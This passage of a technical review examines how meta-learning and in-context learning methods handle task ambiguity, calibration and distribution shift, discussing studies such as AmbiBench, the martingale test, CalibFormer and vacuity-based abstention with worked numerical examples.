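The comparison in the last row may be flawed. Guessing an angle at random gives an average error of 90 degrees, so the transformer neural process had learned almost nothing. PLATIPUS also did much worse than MAML on this task, with an error of 58 degrees against 22. These methods may be unsuited to the problem or may have needed different settings. Park and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, as Finn and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had done before them, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's.

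The main results of the LUMA paper cover prediction error and detection but not calibration, although LUMA gives a standard deviation with every prediction and a test would have been simple. One could count how often the true value falls within the 90% interval, first on familiar tasks and then on the quadratics. The result on the quadratics would be especially useful because a Gaussian process's uncertainty does not depend on the labels. LUMA's intervals on an unfamiliar curve should therefore be as narrow as on a familiar one from the same family with the same inputs, which would leave only the alarm to show that the curve is unfamiliar.

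LUMA also assumes Gaussian labels, so it applies to numerical answers and not yet to classes, which Park and colleagues leave to future work. In its present form, it therefore cannot classify the ambiguous faces or label lesions. Some claims for this family of methods go further than the experiments. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), for example, concludes that PLATIPUS's ability to represent uncertainty makes meta-learning much more applicable to medical diagnosis, a use that Finn and colleagues had not tested.

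### Tasks at different distances from the training tasks

Lines, waves and quadratics are either familiar or not, but real tasks vary by degrees. Even tasks from one standard benchmark can differ greatly in difficulty. In *Probabilistic task modelling for meta-learning*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2021) ran MAML on 15,504 test tasks from mini-ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Each task had five classes with one example per class, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. MAML's accuracy ranged from 20% to 70% depending on the task. An average over all the tasks would hide that MAML did no better than guessing on some of them.

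Nguyen and colleagues took this spread as a sign that some test tasks are less closely related to the training tasks than others. They represent each task as a mixture of recurring "themes" in its pictures and compare the mixtures to measure how far apart two tasks are, which doesn't require fitting a classifier to each task. However, the mixture for a new task depends on its pictures and not on their labels, so the method can flag unusual pictures but cannot detect that two rules fit the same pictures. Sorting a set of objects by shape and sorting them by colour would look like the same task.

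Research on in-context learning has varied the distance between training and test tasks more systematically. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trains transformers on part of a space of linear tasks and tests them on tasks outside that part. Its starting point is that success there depends on the kind of shift. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) instead moves the test tasks step by step away from the most common training tasks, and gives a bound on the error:

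error on the test tasks ≤ M × error on tasks from the training distribution

M is the largest ratio of a task's frequency in the test to its frequency in training. The test error is an average over tasks, and switching from training to test frequencies multiplies each task's weight in that average by at most M.

The shape of the training distribution determines how quickly M grows. If the slopes of the training lines follow a standard normal distribution, slopes near 5 are about 270,000 times rarer than slopes near 0. Moving a narrow group of test tasks from 0 to 5 therefore raises M by roughly that factor. With a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, the factor is only 26. The actual error can be far below the bound. In the experiments, it rose with distance, and heavier tails reduced the rise. Heavier-tailed training also made the model less accurate on tasks from its own training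 distribution.

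## Controlled experiments with language models

Nobody can list all the tasks in a large language model's training data, so experimenters control the prompt instead. They write examples that fit exactly two rules, or generate data with a known probability, and compare the model with a learner that is given the process that generated the examples.

### AmbiBench

Tamkin and colleagues built the AmbiBench benchmark in 2022 for their paper on language models. Its six tasks come in three pairs. Both tasks in a pair apply to every sentence, and the answer is always X or Y. In the first pair, the label depends on whether the sentence mentions a human or an animal in one task, and on whether its location is indoors or outdoors in the other. The second pair concerns religious leaders and the gender of a pronoun, and the third concerns proper nouns and negation.

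The first test gave two labelled examples that fitted both tasks, such as an animal outdoors labelled X and a human indoors labelled Y. The query was a case where the two tasks required different labels, such as a human outdoors. Without an instruction, no learner can reliably beat 50%, and people and many of the models scored about that. When the instruction named the category, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did poorly, including two with about 175 billion parameters but no such training.

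Surprisingly, people got every negation question right even when the instruction withheld the category. Tamkin and colleagues suggest this is because negation stands out to people. Only about eight people saw those questions, but eight people guessing would all be right just 0.4% of the time. A preference for negation would produce wrong answers whenever the user had meant the other task in the pair.

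In the second test, the examples arrived one at a time, up to 20, with the correct label after each. Every model received 720 prompts, and 96 people received one each. The two features varied independently, so each example after the first had a 50% chance of separating the tasks. After five examples, only one prompt in 16 still fitted both tasks. Tamkin and colleagues compared the models and people with a *Bayesian oracle*, which guesses until the examples identify the task and is always right afterwards. Its accuracy after five examples is 97%. An ideal learner would do slightly better, because even while both tasks still fit, they give the same answer to half the queries.

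The best model, text-davinci-002, significantly outperformed the people, who did about as well as the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 Jumbo and OpenAI's much smaller curie. Larger models did not always do better, since curie beat the 175-billion-parameter davinci. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling these results superhuman, because the participants may have become tired or distracted over 20 questions. The models date from 2022, so their ranking is out of date. The comparison with the oracle is more useful, because all the models fell well short of it and still made mistakes after the examples had ruled out one of the two tasks.

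Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. Both features varied in these prompts, but only one determined the label. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 and appeared to outperform it over the first eight examples. In a control version, only the feature that determined the label varied, so the prompts were never ambiguous. Fine-tuning on these prompts brought no improvement. This fits the theory of training on many tasks, since unambiguous prompts don't reward a model for weighing up rival tasks. But the test tasks had the same structure as the training tasks, with two features and two letters, so the experiment cannot show whether the skill carries over to messier kinds of ambiguity.

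AmbiBench scores only the X or Y label, so a model gets no credit for asking the user which category they meant. In a small follow-up, Tamkin and colleagues asked the two best models to name the withheld category after all 20 examples. The models sometimes named the religious leader and proper noun categories correctly but had difficulty with the others, even though they labelled the sentences well, so a user could not have reliably found out which task they had inferred just by asking.

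Another follow-up used a more realistic request, with two examples showing the command for creating cloud storage for a named person. Both people had Japanese names, and both commands put the storage in Japan. For people with other names, text-davinci-002 sometimes kept the location in Japan and sometimes changed it. It changed the location far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding a third example with a name of the same origin as the one in the query made the model's answers nearly perfect. Tamkin and colleagues note that a user could easily miss the problem in a long command with many settings.

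### The martingale test

Even a model that eventually identifies the right task may be too confident or not confident enough before it does. Falck and colleagues tested for such errors using the martingale property, which requires that a model's predictions not change, on average, when it is given data it generated itself.

They illustrate the problem with a trial of a headache drug in 100 patients, half of whom take the new drug and half ibuprofen. After 50 patients, the company wants to know whether it can stop early. It gives the results so far to a language model, which generates outcomes for the other 50. The company repeats this many times and bases its decision on the average. This makes sense only if the generated outcomes add no information beyond the real results.

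Suppose that 15 of the first 50 patients are free of symptoms, and a Bayesian learner began by treating every success rate as equally likely. It now gives the next patient a 16/52 = 30.8% chance of success. If it invents a success, this rises to 17/53 = 32.1%, and if it invents a failure, it falls to 16/53 = 30.2%. The learner invents a success 30.8% of the time, so its average prediction is

0.308 × 32.1% + 0.692 × 30.2% = 30.8%

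which is where it started. Now suppose a language model overreacts to successes and raises its prediction to 36% after inventing one. Its average becomes 32.0%, so one invented patient has made the drug look better by 1.2 points, and another 49 could make it look better still. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

The three experiments used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. They tested whether the average outcome drifted as the invented sequence grew longer, and whether outcomes close together in the sequence were related in the same way as outcomes far apart. A Bayesian model went through the same procedure to show how much variation to expect by chance.

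| Data | Real examples | Invented examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures, with a success rate of 30%, 50% or 70% | 50 | 25 | Most models passed, but GPT-4 failed at two of the three rates |
| The same | 50 | 100 | More frequent failures |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | Clear failures by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Sentences reporting a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed |

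We should expect some failures on long sequences. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short sequences and removed outliers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on sequences of successes and failures than the larger GPT-3, possibly because OpenAI had trained them to follow instructions.

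A further check measured epistemic uncertainty by the spread of success rates across the invented sequences. For a Bayesian learner, this spread should roughly halve when the number of real examples quadruples. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident with few examples. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This counts against the theory that a language model infers its task by Bayes' theorem if the theory is taken literally, but not against a looser version in which the model does so approximately. The test also doesn't measure calibration. A model that always predicts 50% passes it perfectly, since invented data never change its prediction, and a model that fails could still be well calibrated on the next real query. But if a model fails,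 its own continuations can't be used to work out how much of its uncertainty more data would remove.

Developers who train their own model can make this use safer in ways that aren't available to someone using a finished model. Ye and Namkoong compared three ways of training small transformers to ignore the order of their examples. Restricting which examples the model could attend to worked better than shuffling the training data or adding a penalty for order effects.

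### Shuffled examples and an extra query

Jayasekera and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no retraining. They run the model with the examples in several random orders and average the predictions. The average depends less on any particular order, though each order needs a separate run.

It is harder to split the uncertainty in two, because the entropy formula requires the model's prediction under each candidate task, and a language model does not provide a list of them. Jayasekera and colleagues use an extra query z instead. The model predicts an answer u to z, and they add the pair to the examples as though it were real. The model then answers the original query x again. They do this for the possible answers to z and calculate

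V = Σ p(u | z, D) · H[p(y | x, D, z, u)], summed over all answers u

For a Bayesian learner, V is never below the expected entropy given the task, because the answer to one extra query cannot be more informative about y than the task is. Subtracting V from the total entropy therefore never overestimates epistemic uncertainty.

The estimate can be much too low, however, if the extra query is a poor choice. Suppose again that tasks A and B have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and disagree about the original query. These are the results in bits:

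| Label noise | Do the tasks disagree on the extra query? | V | Estimated epistemic uncertainty | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| None | Yes | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10% | Yes | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

An extra query does not help identify the task if the tasks agree on it, so the method tries many extra queries and keeps the one with the lowest V. With 10% noise, even the best single query recovers only a little over half of the epistemic uncertainty.

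Before using an extra query, Jayasekera and colleagues check that it leaves the original prediction roughly unchanged on average. This is the martingale requirement for one invented example. They acknowledge that a model can meet this requirement without being Bayesian.

For questions in ordinary language, another language model creates the extra queries by rephrasing the original question. The model being tested may copy its first answer when it sees nearly the same question again. V would then be close to zero, and all the uncertainty would count as epistemic even if the question had no clear answer. The check on the average prediction would not catch this, because each answer would appear as often as it did the first time, leaving the average unchanged.

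They tested whether the method could detect unfamiliar questions. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct received 15 yes-or-no questions with answers from one dataset, followed by new questions from that dataset and from another. These are the AUCs for ranking the unfamiliar questions as more uncertain:

| Source of the examples | Source of the unfamiliar questions | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
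| BoolQA | HotpotQA | 0.355 | 0.600 |
| HotpotQA | BoolQA | 0.712 | 0.780 |
| HotpotQA | PubMedQA | 0.754 | 0.775 |
| PubMedQA | HotpotQA | 0.382 | 0.483 |
| BoolQA | PubMedQA | 0.570 | 0.395 |
| PubMedQA | BoolQA | 0.679 | 0.471 |

The epistemic estimate did better than total uncertainty in four of the six rows, which Jayasekera and colleagues take as support for separating the two. But its average AUC is 0.584, compared with 0.575 for total uncertainty, and it did worse than guessing in three rows.

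Total uncertainty was lower on HotpotQA questions than on the others, whether or not the examples came from HotpotQA. It therefore seems to have measured how easy the questions were for the model as well as how unfamiliar they were. The epistemic estimate corrected this for the pair HotpotQA and BoolQA. But for BoolQA and PubMedQA, total uncertainty worked whichever of the two datasets supplied the examples, and the epistemic estimate failed both ways. A hospital could not tell in advance which of these cases its questions would resemble.

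The split gave better results in a game in which the model had to find the best of five buttons by trying them. Exploring buttons with high epistemic uncertainty, rather than high total uncertainty, reduced losses in the worst runs in all six settings and average losses in four. The other part of the split, V, was more useful for abstention. Dropping exam questions with high V left a set that the model answered more accurately than the set left by dropping those with high total entropy.

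### A hidden rule in modular arithmetic

The experiments in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* use tasks simple enough to check by hand. Qchohi and Rossi trained small transformers on rules of the form

z = ax + by (mod p)

which means that z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by p. Each prompt gave values of x, y and z but not a or b, and the transformer had to predict z for a new x and y.

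With p = 7, there are 49 possible rules. The example x = 1, y = 2, z = 5 fits seven of them, and a second example, x = 3, y = 1, z = 5, leaves only a = 1, b = 2. A Bayesian learner that starts with all the rules equally likely would have 5.6 bits of uncertainty about the rule before seeing any examples, 2.8 after one and none after two. All of this uncertainty is epistemic, because the labels have no noise.

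Qchohi and Rossi found a different pattern when they varied the number of examples from 1 to 32. Accuracy rose throughout. Measured aleatoric uncertainty, which should have been zero, started high and fell until it levelled off, while measured epistemic uncertainty first rose and then fell sharply.

How they measured uncertainty explains much of this. They drew several sets of network weights from an approximate posterior and counted disagreement between the resulting networks' predictions as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose each network has learned to solve such puzzles and receives only the first example above. For most new queries, the seven remaining rules give seven different answers, so every network assigns each answer a probability of one in seven. Their predictions are identical, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero, and the 2.8 bits that come from not knowing the rule count as aleatoric.

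Qchohi and Rossi also attribute the fall in aleatoric uncertainty to the task becoming less ambiguous. They suggest that the early rise in epistemic uncertainty reflects the model's initial uncertainty about the task. Another possible explanation is that the networks start out equally uncertain and then differ in how much they learn from the next few examples.

Their test with random label errors blurs the distinction further, because the errors raised both kinds of uncertainty. They point out that one might have expected mainly epistemic uncertainty to rise, since wrong labels make the rule harder to infer. Epistemic uncertainty also rose more when the method of drawing the weights varied only the last layer of the network than when it varied all the layers.

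Disagreement between the networks did reflect how well training had gone. It was high with few training tasks and dropped sharply at 256 and 512 tasks, when the transformers also became good at rules they had never seen. Low disagreement can therefore mean that a model is good at inferring rules in general, even though seven rules still fit its current prompt.

This makes it much harder to measure a model's uncertainty about the task. A developer who uses disagreement between networks to detect ambiguous prompts may miss those for which every network's predictions are equally uncertain. Someone who dismisses the aleatoric part as noise may also overlook the ambiguity. Measuring uncertainty about the task requires keeping the network the same and varying the task, as Jayasekera and colleagues try to do with their extra query.

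### Holding the task fixed inside the model

Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, try to hold the task fixed by intervening in the model's internal calculations. They build on evidence that a few attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a prompt, carry most of what the model has inferred about its task. They add up the outputs of the 20 most influential heads, insert the sum about a third of the way through the network, and treat the model's new prediction as its prediction for a known task. They use the entropy of that prediction as their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and count the rest of the total uncertainty as epistemic.

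The formula requires an average over all the tasks that fit the prompt, but this method normally uses only one vector. If the examples fit both A and B, the vector may represent a mixture of the two. The entropy would then include uncertainty about the task, and ambiguity would again count as aleatoric. Averaging over several vectors made little difference in the tests, but all of the vectors came from the same run of the same prompt.

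To test the estimate, Chung and colleagues changed prompts in ways that should raise only one kind of uncertainty. They measured how consistently an estimate rose with the size of the change, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated. In one test, the query had two right answers, and they varied how many of the examples also had two. The estimate's correlations were 0.64, 0.44 and 0.29 for the three sizes of Llama 2, compared with 0.51, 0.43 and 0.21 for plain entropy.

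Another test used wrong labels for a growing share of the examples, across five models and five datasets. The new estimate beat plain entropy in 16 of the 25 combinations, but its average correlation was only 0.46, compared with 0.45 for plain entropy. Plain entropy needs no access to the model's internals, whereas the new method needs tuning for each model.

Finally, they rephrased queries and inserted special characters, which should raise epistemic uncertainty without changing the aleatoric estimate. The estimate's correlations were close to zero for the two larger Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, as expected, but 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. Total entropy also hardly responded for the first three models, so there was little epistemic uncertainty for the method to separate.

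### Calibration and the number of examples

Most users see a single confidence figure, and giving the model more examples does not reliably make that figure better calibrated. Qchohi and Rossi report that *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that adding examples can worsen calibration before improving it, and that miscalibration is most noticeable with few examples. They also cite *Uncertainty Unveiled* (2025), which found that long prompts with many examples can reduce both total and epistemic uncertainty. But lower uncertainty improves calibration only if accuracy rises to match.

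Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, also found that accuracy usually rose with more examples, while calibration improved only slightly on average and varied erratically on individual datasets. On one dataset, where the model had to decide whether to call a software tool, calibration error grew while accuracy stayed about the same.

One way to correct a language model's confidence is to test it on the examples already in the prompt. The model reads from left to right, so when it predicts the fifth example's label, it has seen only the first four labels. Comparing each prediction with the actual label gives a small test of the model on the current task, with no extra labels needed. If the model was 95% confident throughout but right on only seven examples out of ten, it is probably overconfident on the query too.

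Their calibrator, CalibFormer, is a transformer with 0.61 million parameters. For each example, it receives the model's two highest probabilities and three measures of how well the model did on the previous example. From this record, it predicts the chance that the answer to the query is right. Dhar and colleagues trained it on three language models and ten classification datasets, then tested it on other models and datasets without further training. These are the average calibration errors with randomly chosen examples, in percentage points:

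| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

The Gemini figures cover four datasets and the others eight. *Temperature scaling* flattens or sharpens all the probabilities by the amount that best fits the examples in the prompt. The table shows the better of the two versions that Dhar and colleagues tried, and that version accounts for more than half of the improvement in every row. Both methods learn from the model's mistakes within the prompt, which matters more than the design of the calibrator. In a further comparison, logistic regression, a far simpler method, reached 5.7 points when it had a summary of the same record of mistakes, compared with 5.4 for CalibFormer and 18.1 for the uncorrected models.

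One of the datasets, MedQA, consists of medical exam questions. CalibFormer reduced the error on MedQA from 11.3 to 4.1 points for Gemini and from 28.8 to 7.6 for Gemma, though temperature scaling was slightly better for Gemma, at 7.2. The correction could increase the error when a model was already well calibrated. With examples chosen for their similarity to the query, Qwen's error on MedQA rose from 4.4 to 5.6 points.

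CalibFormer works only for classification and comes with no guarantee. The correction assumes that the model's performance on the examples is a good guide to its performance on the query, and in these tests both came from the same dataset. An ambiguous prompt can break this assumption. Suppose the examples are red squares and blue circles. A model that sorts by shape labels them all correctly. If it is just as confident about a blue square, CalibFormer receives the same numbers as it would for another red square, so it must give both the same corrected confidence.

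## Benchmark measurements: does few-shot confidence hold when the data change?

A clinic with 20 labelled cases cannot measure its model's calibration precisely, but researchers can test a model on thousands of small tasks from a standard dataset and count its mistakes at each level of confidence. Most of these benchmarks take their test tasks from the same source as the training tasks, so a good score shows only that the model's confidence is accurate on data from that source.

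### One photograph per class

*Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2020) proposed VAMPIRE, a Bayesian version of MAML. Like PLATIPUS, VAMPIRE samples weights from a normal distribution, but it fits the variance as well as the mean to each context set. Its sampled models' predictions can therefore differ more when the examples leave more uncertainty about the task.

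They compared VAMPIRE's calibration with that of four earlier methods on mini-ImageNet. Each task had five classes with one labelled photograph per class, and the test covered all 15,504 ways of choosing five classes from the 20 reserved for testing. VAMPIRE had the lowest ECE and the lowest *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of predictions. The results appear as a bar chart, which shows the ranking more clearly than the size of the differences between methods.

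Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Meta-learning with Implicit Task-specific Posteriors*, then replaced the normal distribution with a second network that turns random noise into a full set of weights. On the same kind of task, their method, SImPa, had a lower ECE than MAML, PLATIPUS, Bayesian MAML and another Bayesian variant called ABML. But it took more than 48 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 for MAML.

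The two papers rank the older methods differently. In the first, ABML's calibration on mini-ImageNet was disappointing, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest was due to overfitting, but in the second, ABML came closest to SImPa. Both papers also tested calibration on a mixture of sine waves and straight lines, where PLATIPUS did better than Bayesian MAML in the first paper and slightly worse in the second. If the same researchers can get a different order by running the methods again, small differences in these rankings are weak evidence that one method is better calibrated than another.

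Calibration doesn't require high accuracy. ABML ranked second on calibration, but its published accuracy on these tasks was 45.0%, compared with 51.7% for SImPa.

SImPa comes with a PAC-Bayes guarantee, an upper limit on the average loss on new tasks that holds with a chosen probability. The guarantee assumes that the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and it concerns the loss, not the calibration error. It is also too loose to be informative. One of the terms that make up the limit is at least

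√( m ln m / (2ε(m − 1)) )

where m is the number of training tasks and ε is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, which Nguyen and colleagues set to 0.1. With 20 tasks the term comes to 4.0, and it grows with more tasks. The loss itself can never exceed 1, because they clip it.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because SImPa adapts a network of 32,645 weights, while few-shot learning today usually starts from a pretrained model with millions or billions.

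### Calibration of numerical answers

When the answer is a number, calibration concerns *quantiles*. A model's 10% quantile is the value below which it predicts 10% of the true answers will fall. The ECE is the average gap between each quantile's level and the share of true answers that fall below it, across nine levels from 10% to 90%.

MAML predicts a single value for each input, so all its quantiles are the same. If half the true answers fall below that value, the gaps are 40, 30, 20, 10, 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, and the ECE is 0.22. A model whose intervals are centred correctly but far too wide also scores 0.22, because no answers fall below its lower quantiles and all fall below its upper ones. An ECE near 0.22 therefore suggests that the stated spread is useless, but we can't tell from it whether the spread is too narrow or too wide.

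*Meta-Learning to Calibrate Gaussian Processes with Deep Kernels for Regression Uncertainty Estimation* (Iwata and Kumagai, 2023) adds a correction to a model much like deep kernel transfer, which applies a Gaussian process to features from a neural network. The correction depends on where each label in the context set fell within the model's predicted distribution. If they all fell between the 30% and 70% quantiles, the predictions are too wide, and the correction narrows them.

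The same few examples are used both to fit the model and to correct it. This is risky because a model usually fits its own examples better than new ones, which makes its spread look too wide. Training reduces the risk by penalizing calibration errors on separate queries from each training task. The alternative is to fit the model on half the examples and correct it with the other half. On one climate dataset with ten examples, this raised the average of the squared error and the ECE from 0.167 to 0.255.

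They tested the method on two climate measures across North America, exam marks from different schools, and two sets of weekly sales. These are the ECEs with 10 and 30 examples per task:

| | Corrected, 10 | Corrected, 30 | Uncorrected, 10 | Uncorrected, 30 | Neural process, 10 | Neural process, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and moisture | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.139 | 0.144 | 0.125 | 0.113 |
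| Temperature | 0.106 | 0.082 | 0.123 | 0.116 | 0.086 | 0.084 |
| Exam marks | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| Grocery sales | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.184 | 0.183 | 0.164 | 0.184 |
| Other product sales | 0.073 | 0.076 | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.075 | 0.080 |

The correction helped on every dataset except the exam marks, where there was probably nothing to correct. Each task had only 30 queries, so the share of answers below each quantile varies by chance. If Iwata and Kumagai calculated the ECE separately for each task, as their formula suggests, even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.06. All three methods score about that on the exam marks. But a model could get the same score by predicting the school's overall spread of marks for every pupil, without distinguishing strong pupils from weak ones.

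More examples did not reliably improve calibration. On the heat and moisture data, the uncorrected model's mean squared error fell from 0.229 to 0.064 as the number of examples rose from 10 to 30, yet its ECE rose slightly. Dhar and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where adding examples improved accuracy much more than calibration.

The largest gain, on grocery sales, is also the least certain. That dataset has 13 tasks, and only two or three were available for testing in each run. When the number of examples rose from 20 to 30, the mean squared error fell by more than three quarters for every method, including those that learn each task from scratch. Ten more examples are unlikely to have caused such a large drop, which more likely came from a few extreme sales figures in the smaller tests.

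None of these tests involved a shift. Iwata and Kumagai assigned tasks to training and testing at random, so neighbouring regions of North America could easily be split between the two. They note that their training objective improves performance on new tasks when those tasks have the same distribution as the training tasks. Testing the climate model only on regions hotter than any in the training data would have been a simple way to see how it performs when the distributions differ.

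### Temperature scaling before and after a shift

Poor calibration is not limited to models with few examples. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on three datasets with hundreds or thousands of pictures per class. These are not few-shot tests, and the results below involve no shift:

| | Accuracy, ordinary training | ECE, ordinary training | Accuracy, focal loss | ECE, focal loss |
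|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 0.034 | 94.4% | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.8% | 0.092 | 75.9% | 0.018 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64.5% | 0.055 | 62.9% | 0.016 |

*Focal loss* reduces the reward for becoming more confident about pictures the model already classifies correctly. On CIFAR-100, it greatly improved calibration but lowered accuracy by about one point.

Xie, Tang and colleagues also found that calibration was best early in training. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was lowest after 60 of 200 passes through the data, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. The same happened when they fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning a model for too long on ten examples might well have the same effect, but their experiments used full datasets.

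A cheaper remedy is to correct the confidence after training. Temperature scaling, which Dhar and colleagues used as a baseline, divides the network's raw scores z by a single number T before turning them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all classes j

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The most probable label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose the T that best fits labelled examples the model did not train on.

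Suppose a model choosing between two labels has 98% confidence in every answer (odds of 49 to 1) but is right only 87.5% of the time (odds of 7 to 1). With two labels, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so it makes the model's confidence match its accuracy. If the data then shift so that accuracy falls to 60% while the raw confidence stays at 98%, the corrected confidence stays at 87.5%, which is 27.5 points too high. The right temperature would now be 9.6, but finding it requires labelled examples from after the shift.

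In this example, the old correction is still better than none, since the raw confidence would be 38 points too high. But the correction would make the confidence less accurate if the new data were easier. If accuracy rose to 98%, the raw confidence would be exactly right and the corrected confidence would be 10.5 points too low.

Ovadia and colleagues (2019), the usual reference for this problem, studied ordinary classifiers rather than few-shot learners. Xie, Tang and colleagues cite their work for the finding that corrections applied after training, including temperature scaling, perform poorly under distribution shift. Task ambiguity is another reason to expect this. If a model has inferred the wrong task, and its temperature was fitted on data where that task and the right one rarely disagree, its confidence will be far too high once inputs on which they disagree become common.

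### Abstaining after a shift

In *Multidimensional Belief Quantification for Label-Efficient Meta-Learning*, Pandey and Yu (2022) tested a few-shot learner on shifted data. They reported accuracy on the queries the model was most certain about, not ECE.

Their model, Units-ML, adapts to a task as MAML does, but its last layer gives an amount of *evidence* for each class, which can be zero or any positive number. With N classes and evidence e₁ to e_N,

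S = N + e₁ + … + e_N

probability of class k = (e_k + 1) / S

vacuity = N / S

*Vacuity* measures how little evidence there is in total. Three cases with five classes show how it differs from ordinary confidence:

| Evidence for the five classes | Highest probability | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 20, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0.44 | 0.2 |

In the last case, the model has plenty of evidence, but the evidence doesn't favor either of two classes. Pandey and Yu measure this conflict separately, as *dissonance*. Two tasks that fit the same examples could produce this kind of conflict, and a system that abstains only when vacuity is high would still answer the query.

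Pandey and Yu also prove that the evidence a model assigns to wrong classes, as a share of S, is at least half its dissonance. High dissonance therefore means that the model has assigned substantial evidence to wrong classes. Low dissonance doesn't rule this out, because a model that assigns all its evidence to one wrong class has zero dissonance.

Without a shift in the data, vacuity was a fairly good guide to which answers were correct. On five-class tasks from CIFAR-FS, a set of small everyday photographs, with five examples per class, accuracy was 76.5% on all queries and 87.2% on the half with the lowest vacuity. VERSA, an earlier Bayesian method, improved similarly, from 74.7% to 84.3%. The model was also right on about 66% of the other half, so referring those queries to a person would have meant reviewing many correct answers.

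The first kind of shift affected only the queries. When Pandey and Yu rotated handwritten characters, accuracy fell and vacuity rose. Near 180 degrees vacuity was low again, because letters such as H, N and O look the same upside down. In another test, the context set came from CIFAR-FS but the queries were pictures of aircraft from another dataset, so none of the five classes was correct. Average vacuity rose from 0.18 to 0.45. With a context set from mini-ImageNet and queries from a dataset of birds, it rose from 0.29 to 0.48. These averages do not show how many of the foreign pictures still had low vacuity, so that a system would answer them wrongly.

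In the second kind of shift, the whole task came from a new dataset, including the labelled examples. This is closer to what a clinic would face with a new type of image. The tasks had five classes and varying numbers of examples:

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy on all queries | Vacuity below 0.2 | Vacuity below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | mini-ImageNet | 71.7% | 83.3% | 92.2% |
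| mini-ImageNet | Birds | 68.0% | 80.0% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-FS | CIFAR-FS | 76.8% | 84.6% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-FS | House numbers | 52.1% | 70.6% | 81.5% |

Abstaining remained useful after both shifts, but the same vacuity limit no longer gave the same error rate. A developer who set the limit at 0.1 on CIFAR-FS would expect 8% of the answers to be wrong, but on house numbers 18.5% were. The error rate on all queries also roughly doubled, from 23% to 48%, so abstaining kept the number of wrong answers much lower but did not cancel the effect of the shift.

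The table omits the answer rate. If far fewer house numbers than CIFAR-FS pictures passed the vacuity limit, the model's uncertainty measure did detect the unfamiliar data, but most cases had to be referred. If about as many passed, the measure largely failed to detect it. Pandey and Yu also point out that their model outperforms every other model when it uses a vacuity limit. But the other models had to answer all the queries, so that comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

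The amount of evidence the model outputs also depends on how heavily training penalizes evidence for wrong classes. Without the penalty, the model was highly confident even when it was wrong, and when the penalty was too large, its vacuity was high on everything. Pandey and Yu used different penalty values for different datasets, so a vacuity of 0.1 has no fixed meaning across models.

### What an average over tasks can hide

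Pandey and Yu also trained one model on aircraft, flowers and drawings together, using tasks with ten classes. On queries with vacuity below 0.1, its accuracy was 90% for drawings, 83% for flowers and 63% for aircraft. On such queries from two datasets that were not in the training data, its accuracy was 71% for traffic signs and 81% for pictures of clothing. The difference between the training datasets was thus larger than the usual effect of a shift, and an average over all the tasks would have hidden it.

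The ECE can hide such differences completely, because a model can be calibrated over all its tasks combined but badly calibrated on each one. This could easily happen on mini-ImageNet, where MAML's accuracy ranged from 20% to 70% depending on the task.

Calculating the ECE for each task separately and then averaging avoids this problem but creates another, since small query sets make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. A better report would give the spread of ECE across tasks, with enough queries in each task to distinguish real miscalibration from chance.

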